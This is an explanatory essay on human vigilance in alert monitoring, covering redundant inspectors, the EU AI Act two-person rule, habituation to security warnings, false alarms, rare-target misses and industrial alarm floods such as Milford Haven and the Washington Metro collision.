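|---|---|---|
| Checks made, area uncovered or time spent | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Share of faults found among those the person looked at | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Memory of what was on the screen | Poor for what the person skipped | Poor even for what the person opened |

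A manager who audits click logs would catch the Berlin participants who skipped checks in the chemical plant, but would see no problem in the logs of the students who worked with the robot.

The circuit-board result warrants some caution. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The statistical comparisons of area and time also left out the last quarter, the only quarter in which the robot missed anything.

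Besides social loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects might explain the result. Students with the robot had seen 240 pictures without one, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely find. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this low-prevalence effect in research on visual search, where it is a concern for mammography and baggage screening. Marks from ordinary software might also have had the same effect as marks from a robot. In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags alone or with a human or robot partner (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020). It found no difference in performance, although people with the robot tended to report the least effort.

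Even if the loss of attention is real, the robot was still worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students working with it found 3.3 of the other five. Together they found 98%, provided the students left the correct marks in place, while students working alone found about 80%. The loss of attention roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7 per session.

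### When two people do better than one

Pairs did much better in two later experiments by Cymek, which simulated mammogram reading. Participants searched noisy images for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Neither inspector searched less than people working alone did. Individuals found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people should find about 64% by the formula above (Cymek gives 65%), so the pairs lost nothing by sharing the task.

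In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a colleague. This imaginary colleague found every target until the last quarter, then missed all nine targets in that quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. That difference may be partly because first inspectors tried harder when they knew a colleague would see their work.

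Pairs again found more targets than individuals, detecting 67% in the last quarter. Two people working independently would be expected to find 59% based on the solo results from that quarter, or 63% based on those from the whole session. Cymek formed the pairs by combining the results of people whose computers were not connected. Pairs also raised more false alarms in both experiments, as expected when either person can raise one.

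People's effort also depends on how reliable their partner is. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked a document after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. Some people work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation.

This pattern is partly sensible. Suppose that one item in 100 is faulty and the first checker misses 5% of the faults. The second checker will see an undetected fault only once in 2,000 items. By the break-even rule for alerts, checking every item may not be worth the effort, however conscientious the person is. But a second checker who has seen no mistakes for weeks has little way of knowing when the first one gets tired or when a kind of fault appears that the machine can't detect.

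Individual accountability seems to help. In the 2018 experiments, when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) reported a similar result in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. Participants with a partner checked less than those working alone, unless they expected the researchers to track their individual performance and tell them the results.

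The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make "glass-cockpit" pilots feel accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Field studies of mammography have mixed results as well. Cymek reports that some found a small gain in cancer detection from a second reader, some found none, and one found that false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. None measured how hard each radiologist looked, so they can't show whether loafing reduced the benefit of a second reader.

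### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check in one case, remote biometric identification, which uses software to identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. This doesn't include systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

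An exemption could cover many of the most serious uses. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed the obligations for this category of high-risk system by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

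The rule requires both people to confirm a match before the organisation can act on it, whereas either person can raise a shared alarm. It therefore mainly protects against false matches. If each person independently confirms 20% of false matches, 4% get through. But the rule also makes correct matches more likely to be rejected. If each person independently rejects 10% of correct matches, 19% fail the check.

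The word "separately" suggests independent judgement, but the paragraph doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's decision. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, as Mishcon de Reya shows. The operator could therefore confirm a match and pass it to a colleague who knows the operator has approved it. If the colleague always agrees, 20% of false matches still get through.

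Hiding the first decision would not make the two people fully independent. They would still be judging the same images, and a stranger who looks enough like the suspect for the software to match them by mistake may also fool both people. Both would also know that the software had proposed the match. Skitka's crews faced a similar situation when the aid gave a wrong instruction, and two-person crews followed it as often as people working alone. Those participants were students in a simulator, so trained staff who know that a mistake could harm someone may be more careful.

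An organisation could measure whether two reviewers' errors are independent by mixing known false matches in with the real ones. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake threats into baggage scans. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the planted matches but both confirm the same one only 4% of the time, their errors are independent. If both confirm the same one nearly 20% of the time, the second reviewer adds almost no protection.

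## Computer security warnings: what repetition does to attention

A security warning on a computer or phone usually appears to one person, who can't leave it to a colleague, so researchers can study repetition separately from diffusion of responsibility. They can also show the same warning many times, change its appearance and record whether people obey it.

### The second showing

Most early studies of computer warnings inferred habituation from behaviour. But someone who clicks through a familiar warning may have stopped noticing it, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. A group at Brigham Young University tried to measure attention more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

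Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further after that. In an earlier scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, though it was steeper for security warnings. They concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

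That conclusion may be right, but weaker brain activity does not necessarily mean that people missed the warning. People need less effort to recognise a picture they have just seen, and someone who recognises a warning at a glance can still obey it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

They also describe an experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The rest could have missed a new and important message because it appeared in a familiar box.

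### Five days in a scanner

A single session can show a response weakening but not whether it recovers overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Participants saw 260 images a day, each for three seconds, and rated how serious each warning was.

Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty appeared just as often but in four versions: one with a warning symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that grew larger. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and some of these were new each day. If participants were merely getting tired, their response to the new images should have fallen too.

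An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, or about 19%, and total fixation time fell by about 11%. These declines are modest, but participants had to rate the warnings and had little else to look at, so people at work might lose interest faster.

Attention partly recovered overnight. The researchers estimated that each repeat showing within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. The next morning, people regained an average of 0.37, about half of the day's loss, so they started each day a little lower than the last.

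This pattern fits habituation, since partial recovery after a pause is one of its defining characteristics. It is hard to explain as a judgement that the warnings were unreliable, because nothing bad could happen to the participants in the scanner, whether they looked carefully or not, and a night's sleep gave them no new evidence about the warnings.

People's responses to a warning should also recover less after each round of habituation, but the evidence for this is weak. Vance and colleagues report that overnight recovery in eye movements shrank during the week. The test statistic they give corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they found no significant trend in the brain scans.

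Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Fixations on them fell about a third more slowly within a day than fixations on the unchanging warnings, and about a fifth more slowly over the whole week. The benefit came entirely from this slower decline, as attention to the changing warnings didn't recover more overnight.

The result could be due to novelty, because a habituated response should revive when the stimulus changes, or to the versions being more striking than the originals. The researchers had picked these four from an earlier set of 12 because they held attention best, and people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli than to weak ones. A warning that was always red and always jiggled might have held attention nearly as well. The experiment did not include one, so it can't separate the effect of changing a warning from the effect of making it more striking.

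### Three weeks of permission warnings

To test whether lost attention leads to worse decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it belonged to somebody else. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to download, try and rank three apps from a new category. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

Most requests were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Others were for permission to charge purchases to the student's credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. The researchers told students never to install an app that requested any of these four permissions, and students had to pass a quiz on the rule before they started. They also learned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

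Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be counted. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, far fewer than the participants in the scanner saw. About 37% of the 7,248 warnings listed a forbidden permission.

| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The share of risky apps that students installed rose from 13% to 45% with the unchanging warning, but only to 24% with the changing one. Changing the warning's appearance therefore prevented about two-thirds of the increase, a large effect for a cosmetic change. Students were no more likely to heed the changing warning at first, so its designs were probably not much more frightening or persuasive than the standard one.

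The benefit lasted for the full three weeks, but students were still obeying fewer warnings as time went on. In the researchers' statistical model, obedience declined a little less than half as fast with changing warnings. If both trends had continued, students with changing warnings would have fallen to 55% obedience after roughly six or seven weeks instead of three. This forecast may overstate the decline, since habituation usually levels off. The researchers also kept the warnings fresh by rotating 16 designs in groups of four.

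The cry-wolf effect could account for part of the decline. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the group with changing warnings still obeyed them much more often. Their argument holds for the 21-point gap between the groups, because a new colour is no reason to think a warning has become more accurate. It doesn't explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, which might be due to habituation, disbelief or boredom with the task.

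Students' odds of rejecting a risky app also roughly doubled after a break of at least a day, which fits the overnight recovery seen in the scanner. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, since the two-sided p-value is about 0.06.

All the students in the changing group noticed the changes, and they still paid more attention to the warnings. It is unclear whether people would tolerate changing warnings for years. In a prepared statement quoted in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, said that the trick was to vary warnings enough to hold attention without annoying people. She also said that even a few variations could make a substantial difference over time. Designers could try varying permission requests from AI agents in the same way.

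Rewriting one warning may not be enough if people have already habituated to similar messages. Vance and colleagues cite a survey of phone use in which Android users received nearly 26 notifications a day. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to such notifications can carry over to security warnings, even when people consciously know the difference between the two. A person might therefore tune out a security warning the first time it appears because it looks like earlier notifications. In the paper's three experiments, giving warnings a distinct look or requiring a different kind of interaction reduced the carry-over.

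### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013, many security specialists believed that people ignored warnings almost regardless of their content. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief in *Alice in Warningland* with data from ordinary browsing. They recorded more than 25 million warnings shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users who had agreed to share data, and calculated how often those users clicked through to the page anyway.

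The browsers gave three kinds of warning. Malware warnings appeared for sites that could infect a computer, and phishing warnings for sites that tried to trick people into revealing information such as passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, which meant an attacker might be intercepting the connection.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
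|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six categories. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored far more warnings, partly because those studies tested older designs. In one study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

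The warnings differed greatly in accuracy. Malware and phishing warnings came from a list that Google maintained, and Akhawe and Felt describe its false-positive rate as negligible. SSL warnings also appeared when a website was merely set up badly. Earlier research had found that such mistakes triggered false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites. Clicking through an SSL warning may therefore have been a good decision, and the browser data cannot show how often it was.

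Repetition is a less convincing explanation for why people clicked through 70% of SSL warnings and 23% of malware warnings. Over a little more than a month, Chrome browsers that showed any SSL warnings showed an average of 3.7, and those that showed any malware warnings showed an average of 2.8. That difference seems too small to explain the gap in click-through rates, although the averages may hide some people who saw dozens, and warnings from earlier months also count. Still, the students in the app-store experiment saw more warnings in a typical day than these browsers showed on average in the whole month, which may be why habituation was so much more visible among them.

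Responses to SSL warnings show some signs of fatigue. The most common kind in Chrome, 56% of the total, appeared when the browser did not recognise the organisation vouching for the site. People clicked through 82% of these, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about an expired certificate made up 18%. People clicked through 57% of those and took longer, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds.

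Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster clicks on common errors as warning fatigue. They also mention that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an unrecognised certificate produces the same warning on every visit. Three common kinds of error are too few to separate the effect of how often a warning appears from the effect of what it means.

Some possible causes of the gap between Firefox and Chrome have nothing to do with attention. Firefox stored a person's decision to accept a site's certificate, but Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site and visited another nine times, the click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten) for the same behaviour. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have raised the rate by wearing down people's attention.

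Chrome also completely blocked some important sites when their certificates failed. The click-through rate excluded those cases, in which people might have been especially careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. They doubt that Firefox's extra clicks mattered much, because about 85% of people who made the first two of the three clicks needed to get past its SSL warning also made the third.

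### False alarms and the share of alarms people answer

If people click through SSL warnings because most are false, they have stopped believing the warnings. This is the cry-wolf effect, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, the experimenters cancelled an electric shock that participants expected. When the shock was threatened again, participants showed weaker bodily signs of fear. Habituation to the threat could also reduce fear, so the experiments are stronger evidence that fear declines after a cancelled threat than that disbelief is the only cause.

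Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured responses more directly in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Students worked on another task while alarms of differing reliability interrupted them. Most answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. A minority answered either all of the alarms or none.

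Matching seems like a reasonable compromise, but it is usually a poor strategy. In the terms of the break-even rule (precision p, harm averted H and cost C), a person who answers a random share r of alarms gains an average per alarm of

r × (p × H − C)

When the expression in brackets is positive, the gain grows until r reaches 100%. When it is negative, answering none is best. An intermediate share is never better than both extremes.

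Suppose a response costs $10 and averts $100 of harm, and 25% of alarms are true. Answering every alarm gains an average of $15 per alarm. Someone who matches their response rate to the share of true alarms answers only a quarter of them, gains an average of $3.75 per alarm, and misses three-quarters of the real dangers. With the earlier monitor, whose alerts are about 1% true, an engineer who did the same would answer about ten of the day's 1,010 alerts and, on average, catch a harmful action only once every ten days.

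The calculation assumes that people pick alarms at random and have time to answer them all. An operator with other urgent work may have to leave some unanswered. One who can tell which alarms look serious should answer those first, so matching does the most damage when all the alarms look alike.

False alarms can also affect how people behave when the system is silent. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) distinguishes compliance, responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, not checking when there is no alert. Students did a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system. Aids that missed problems seemed to reduce only reliance, while aids that gave false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

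A plausible reason is that people experience every false alarm but discover a miss only if they happen to look, so an aid with many false alarms seems worse than one with as many misses. This is an argument against making detectors as sensitive as possible, but not a decisive one. The experiment compared students' performance on simulated tasks, and the right balance for a real detector also depends on how much harm a miss would do. If a miss can kill someone, a system that annoys its operators with false alarms may still be the better choice, as long as they keep responding to it.

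### Air-traffic controllers who ignored the right alerts

A high rate of false alarms doesn't always produce a cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of alerts from actual air traffic control operations, which warned that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Many of these alerts were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, as you would expect from a cry-wolf effect. But there was no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. In many cases, controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

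Controllers can look at the aircraft tracks and judge the danger themselves. Suppose that, after a glance at the screen, they dismiss 95% of false alerts and mistakenly dismiss 1% of true ones. They would leave about 29% of all alerts unanswered at a centre where 30% are false, and about 57% at a centre where 60% are false. A count of unanswered alerts would make the second centre look far more negligent, even though controllers at both would answer 99% of true alerts. With probability matching, they would answer 70% of true alerts at the first centre and only 40% at the second.

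Most web users cannot easily check whether an SSL warning is a false alarm. The page may look normal even if someone is intercepting the connection, and few people can evaluate a certificate. In Akhawe and Felt's data, people clicked for more information on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. False alarms probably do less harm when operators can check them quickly and independently, so adding a way to do that may be a good alternative to making the detector more accurate.

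The air-traffic study is only limited reassurance. The researchers did not choose which centres had more false alerts, so differences in traffic or staffing could have hidden an effect of those alerts. And when controllers spot a conflict before the alert, their success is little evidence of what they would do if the alert were their only clue. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers depended more on the system for conflicts that were hard to visualise, which are also the cases where a glance at the screen helps least.

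### Rare targets and planted ones

Even someone who opens every alert can miss the dangerous one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using cluttered, simplified versions of baggage X-rays. People searching for tools missed a much larger share of them when few pictures contained one than when many did, a pattern called the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to report seeing one.

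The effect differs from habituation because the pictures can be new every time. People learn that the answer is nearly always no. A reviewer is in the same position if only 1% of her alerts are true, so low precision can do harm in two ways. She may open fewer alerts, and she may miss more of the harmful actions in those she opens. If she opens half of the alerts and recognises 70% of the harmful actions in them, she catches only 35% of the harmful actions that were flagged.

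Some of the misses in such experiments may be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row evidently sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, with experiments in which the effect persisted even when people could correct mistakes. A correction button should help more when the target is easier to recognise.

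This happens to professionals too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed more of the cancers there than when they read the same mammograms in a test set where half the cases had cancer.

Airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. If she flags a bag with no added image, staff search it. If one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a fake threat to one in 100, the screener will see about 10,000 fake threats for every real one. She will still clear most bags, but she gets regular practice at flagging threats.

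The 2007 paper by Wolfe and colleagues offers some support for this approach. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The fake threats also let managers measure each screener's performance, which they could hardly do with real bombs.

Planted images may also help less than they seem to. If they mainly make screeners readier to say "yes", screeners will flag more harmless bags as well as more dangerous ones. An airport that counts only the fake threats found would not record the extra searches. Real bombs are also too rare for the airport to show easily that finding more fakes leads to finding more bombs.

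Screeners may also get better only at finding what the software plants. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items, though they regularly found others. A library of pistols might therefore keep screeners alert to pistols but do little to help them notice an unusual explosive. A varied library, with items that screeners have not learned to recognise as fakes, should work better.

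Other organisations could plant known dangerous cases in a queue of alerts. Unlike a log of clicks, this would reveal reviewers who open alerts without taking in what they contain. But if a reviewer misses 20% of the planted cases, it would take about 250 of them to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At one planted case per 100 alerts, she would have to review about 25,000 alerts.

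## Industrial alarms: a refinery, a metro and ships' bridges

The students in the app-store experiment saw about five warnings a day. When something goes wrong at an industrial plant, operators can get more than that in a few seconds, and even someone who takes every alarm seriously may not have time to respond. Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood.

### The refinery at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several units. Staff shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. About five hours later, a cloud of hydrocarbons from the cracker exploded and injured 26 people.

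The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and reported in 1997 that liquid had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system could not cope with so much liquid, and a pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons.

The control system showed the shut valve as open, and the screens gave operators no overview of the process, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A display comparing how much liquid entered the unit with how much left it could have revealed the build-up despite the false valve reading.

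In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.3 seconds. Nearly nine in ten of the alarms on the system were high priority, so the label hardly helped them choose which to deal with first. HSE concluded that warnings of the real problem got lost among the other alarms, many of which were unnecessary.

If each alarm took 30 seconds to read, understand and act on, two people working without a pause could have handled 43 of the 275, or about 16%. If they had ignored everything below high priority, they would still have had roughly 240 to handle, assuming the alarms in those minutes had the same mix of priorities as the system as a whole.

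This is why overload is a better explanation than habituation. Two fresh operators, not yet used to the alarms, would still have missed most of them, and a new sound or colour would not have given them more time. The cry-wolf effect isn't needed to explain the misses either, because many alarms in a flood are correct, set off by the knock-on effects of one fault. Five hours of alarms may also have dulled the operators' attention, but overload could explain the accident without that.

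The operators could have shut the unit down without reading 275 alarms. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. A rule for when to shut down, agreed before an upset, would spare operators from diagnosing a plant they no longer understand. Shutdowns are expensive and carry their own dangers, so people under pressure have reasons to postpone them.

The engineers of the cruise ship Viking Sky faced an even denser flood of alarms on 23 March 2019. The ship lost power in a storm off Norway and came within about a ship's length of running aground with 1,374 people on board, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first 10 seconds, and the system did not separate urgent ones from minor ones, gCaptain reports.

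The engines had stopped because their tanks held too little lubricating oil for such rough seas. The engineers took 14 minutes to start refilling the tanks and 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working. As at Milford Haven, the instruments were misleading, this time because the oil sensors were inaccurate. The crew had never practised recovering from a full blackout without a standby generator. NSIA says the alarm system's design likely made the engineers less effective, but no recorder captured sound in the engine control room, and the investigators found it hard to tell why the recovery took so long.

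### The Washington Metro

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes a different kind of alarm flood, one that continued week after week.

The Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal along a section of rail to a receiver, and a train's wheels divert the signal, so the system registers the section as occupied. After technicians replaced a part on one circuit on 16 and 17 June, its receiver began to pick up a stray signal and report the section as empty when a train was on it. The circuit missed almost every train for five days. On 22 June, a slow-moving train stopped with its whole length inside the section and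 disappeared from the system, which then commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph.

Software in the control centre checked for faulty circuits. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for track sections that seemed occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 for sections that seemed empty when a train should have been there. That is an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, and many came from circuits that kept switching between occupied and empty.

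The Metro classed these alarms as minor because of the flickering. If a controller did nothing about a minor alarm for 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The computer would have deleted the faulty circuit's alarms in this way for five days.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It inferred this from the number of alarms rather than measuring anyone's attention. Tyson (2010) reported in The Washington Post that, according to an NTSB investigator, controllers were not acknowledging the alarms. But the computer acknowledged alarms for them, so the lack of acknowledgement by controllers is poor evidence that nobody was looking.

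The NTSB also found it unclear what the controllers were supposed to do about these alarms. A controller who noticed every one might reasonably have taken no action. Habituation, the cry-wolf effect and reasoned discounting would all have produced the same lack of recorded responses, and the investigation doesn't distinguish between them.

The final alarm probably couldn't have saved anyone, since the control centre's displays were not designed to give controllers time to warn of a collision. The alarms from the previous five days were more useful, but only to someone who looked at them together, and the controllers saw them one at a time. If 100 circuits produced more than half of the 8,000 weekly alarms, the other 2,900 averaged fewer than 1.4 a week each. Unless the faulty circuit was already one of the noisy 100, a list of alarms by circuit could have shown a maintenance engineer that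 it had jumped from about one alarm a week to one for almost every train.

The Metro had other chances to find the fault. After a near-crash in 2005, it developed a better test for track circuits but did not adopt it widely. Two work crews visited the site in the five days before the collision, and Tyson reports that the test would have shown them that the circuit was not detecting trains. Managers gave low priority to faults in the train-control system, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track*. Train drivers didn't report the circuit because brief losses of the speed signal were common.

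Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to create a real-time alert for lost trains. The system already had too many alarms, so the Metro said it would first develop a better detection method with fewer false alarms. The NTSB expected this to help controllers respond, but published its report too early to know whether it did.

### The horn in the cab

On the Metro, a computer acknowledged alarms that people had not dealt with. Drivers in British train cabs acknowledged alarms by hand, but through habit they could come to do it almost automatically.

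Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a bell as a train approaches a green signal and a horn before a yellow or red one. After the horn, the driver has a few seconds to press a button, which cancels the warning and leaves them in control. Otherwise, the brakes come on. The system ensures that the driver is awake enough to press the button, but not that they have looked at the signal.

The same horn sounds for yellow and red signals. A driver on a busy line may pass many yellow signals for each red one, pressing a button to cancel the horn each time and continuing, perhaps at a lower speed. The train stops if the driver fails to press the button, but pressing it without thinking usually has no consequence. After thousands of repetitions, the horn can become only a cue to press the button.

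Drivers become less likely to check the signal when they press the button, though they may press it faster. The system records only the button press. This differs from habituation as psychologists define it, because the response to the horn doesn't weaken.

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers. The commuter train's warning system was working, so its driver must have cancelled the horn, or the brakes would have come on. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the signal was hard to see and that the driver, who had only recently qualified, probably believed he could proceed. If he thought the signal was yellow, he would have expected the horn, because it sounded for yellow as well as red. Nobody can know whether he cancelled it by reflex.

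The horn was still worth having, as an accident at Southall two years earlier showed. An express passed a red signal there and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express's warning system was switched off because of a fault, so the driver heard no horn.

By the end of 2003, Britain's railways had fitted another system, which brakes a train if it passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver can't prevent the braking by pressing a button. Some drivers reset the system after it stopped their trains and continued without calling the signaller, apparently because they thought it had braked in error. Automatic braking removes the need for a quick human response, but someone still has to find out why the train stopped.

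### What deserves to be an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries can't always automate the response to an alarm, so their engineers have tried to make the alarms fewer and better. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose members run industrial plants, published a guide, EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

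Under ISA-18.2, an alarm alerts an operator to a malfunction, deviation or other abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that a pump has started as planned is not an alarm, because nothing is wrong. A reminder to change a filter next month is not an alarm either, because it can wait. A signal is also not an alarm if the operator can do nothing useful in response, however serious the condition.

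Engineers apply the definition in a review called rationalisation, which usually goes through a plant's alarms one by one:

1. They write down what abnormal condition the alarm reports and what will happen if nobody responds.
2. They write down what the operator should do. If there is nothing to do, they remove the alarm or move the information to a log or a maintenance list.
3. They estimate how long the operator has, and change the threshold if the alarm comes too late.
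4. They set its priority according to the harm and the time available.
5. They look for technical faults. A level that hovers around a threshold, for example, can set off the same alarm hundreds of times unless the system waits a few seconds or ignores small changes.
6. They track how often each alarm sounds afterwards and repeat the review when the plant changes.

In theory, the fourth step would have made a large difference at Milford Haven. ISA-18.2 suggests giving high priority to about 5% of alarms. In a flood of 275, that would be about 14 alarms, which one operator could deal with in seven minutes at 30 seconds each. This assumes that the high-priority alarms include the one that matters, and that a flood contains the same mix of priorities as the whole system.

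Removing bad alarms one by one doesn't prevent alarm floods, because an alarm that is useful on its own can be redundant when twenty others go off for the same fault. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from an association of oil and gas producers, lists ways to suppress alarms based on events or the state of the plant. For instance, if an operator has deliberately stopped a pump, the system can hide its low-flow alarm.

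Suppressing alarms is also risky because it relies on the control system having the plant's state right, and at Milford Haven the system showed a shut valve as open. The Metro's software created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week from flickering circuits, so its designers had it delete any train that vanished from the sensors for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. That rule would also delete a real train that the sensors had stopped detecting.

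The Metro's track-circuit alarms also show why a review has to do more than delete alarms. They would have failed the test because controllers had no clear action to take, yet one circuit's alarms pointed to a fault that killed nine people. The second step would have been enough if it had sent the alarms to maintenance staff, sorted by circuit, but harmful if it had only cleared them from the screen, as the computer was already doing.

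### How far ships are from the targets

The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for managing alarms, IEC 62682, in 2014. In *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, compared the alarms on 11 ships with industrial benchmarks. The report's examples come mostly from engine control rooms, where engineers monitor the machinery.

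The table compares some of the findings, and the Milford Haven figures, with the usual targets in ISA-18.2. The ship figures come from Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) and MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026).

| Measure | Target | What investigators or researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate for each operator | About 6 an hour, 12 at most | 105 an hour on one large cruise ship, 77 on another |
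| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 for each operator | 4,691 on a ship; 275 in 10.7 minutes for two operators at Milford Haven |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% | Nearly 39% on average on the ships |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Nearly 90% at Milford Haven |

The targets are per operator, but the ship figures are for the whole ship, so a ship with three engineers on watch would be closer to the targets than the table suggests. Even so, 105 alarms an hour divided among three people is still 35 each.

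MarineLink reports that fewer than half of the ships stayed under a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, which The Maritime Executive's *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved With Clear Safety Benefits* (2026) describes as best practice on shore. This benchmark is more lenient than ISA-18.2, under which an operator should receive more than 30 alarms in fewer than 1% of hours and about six an hour on average.

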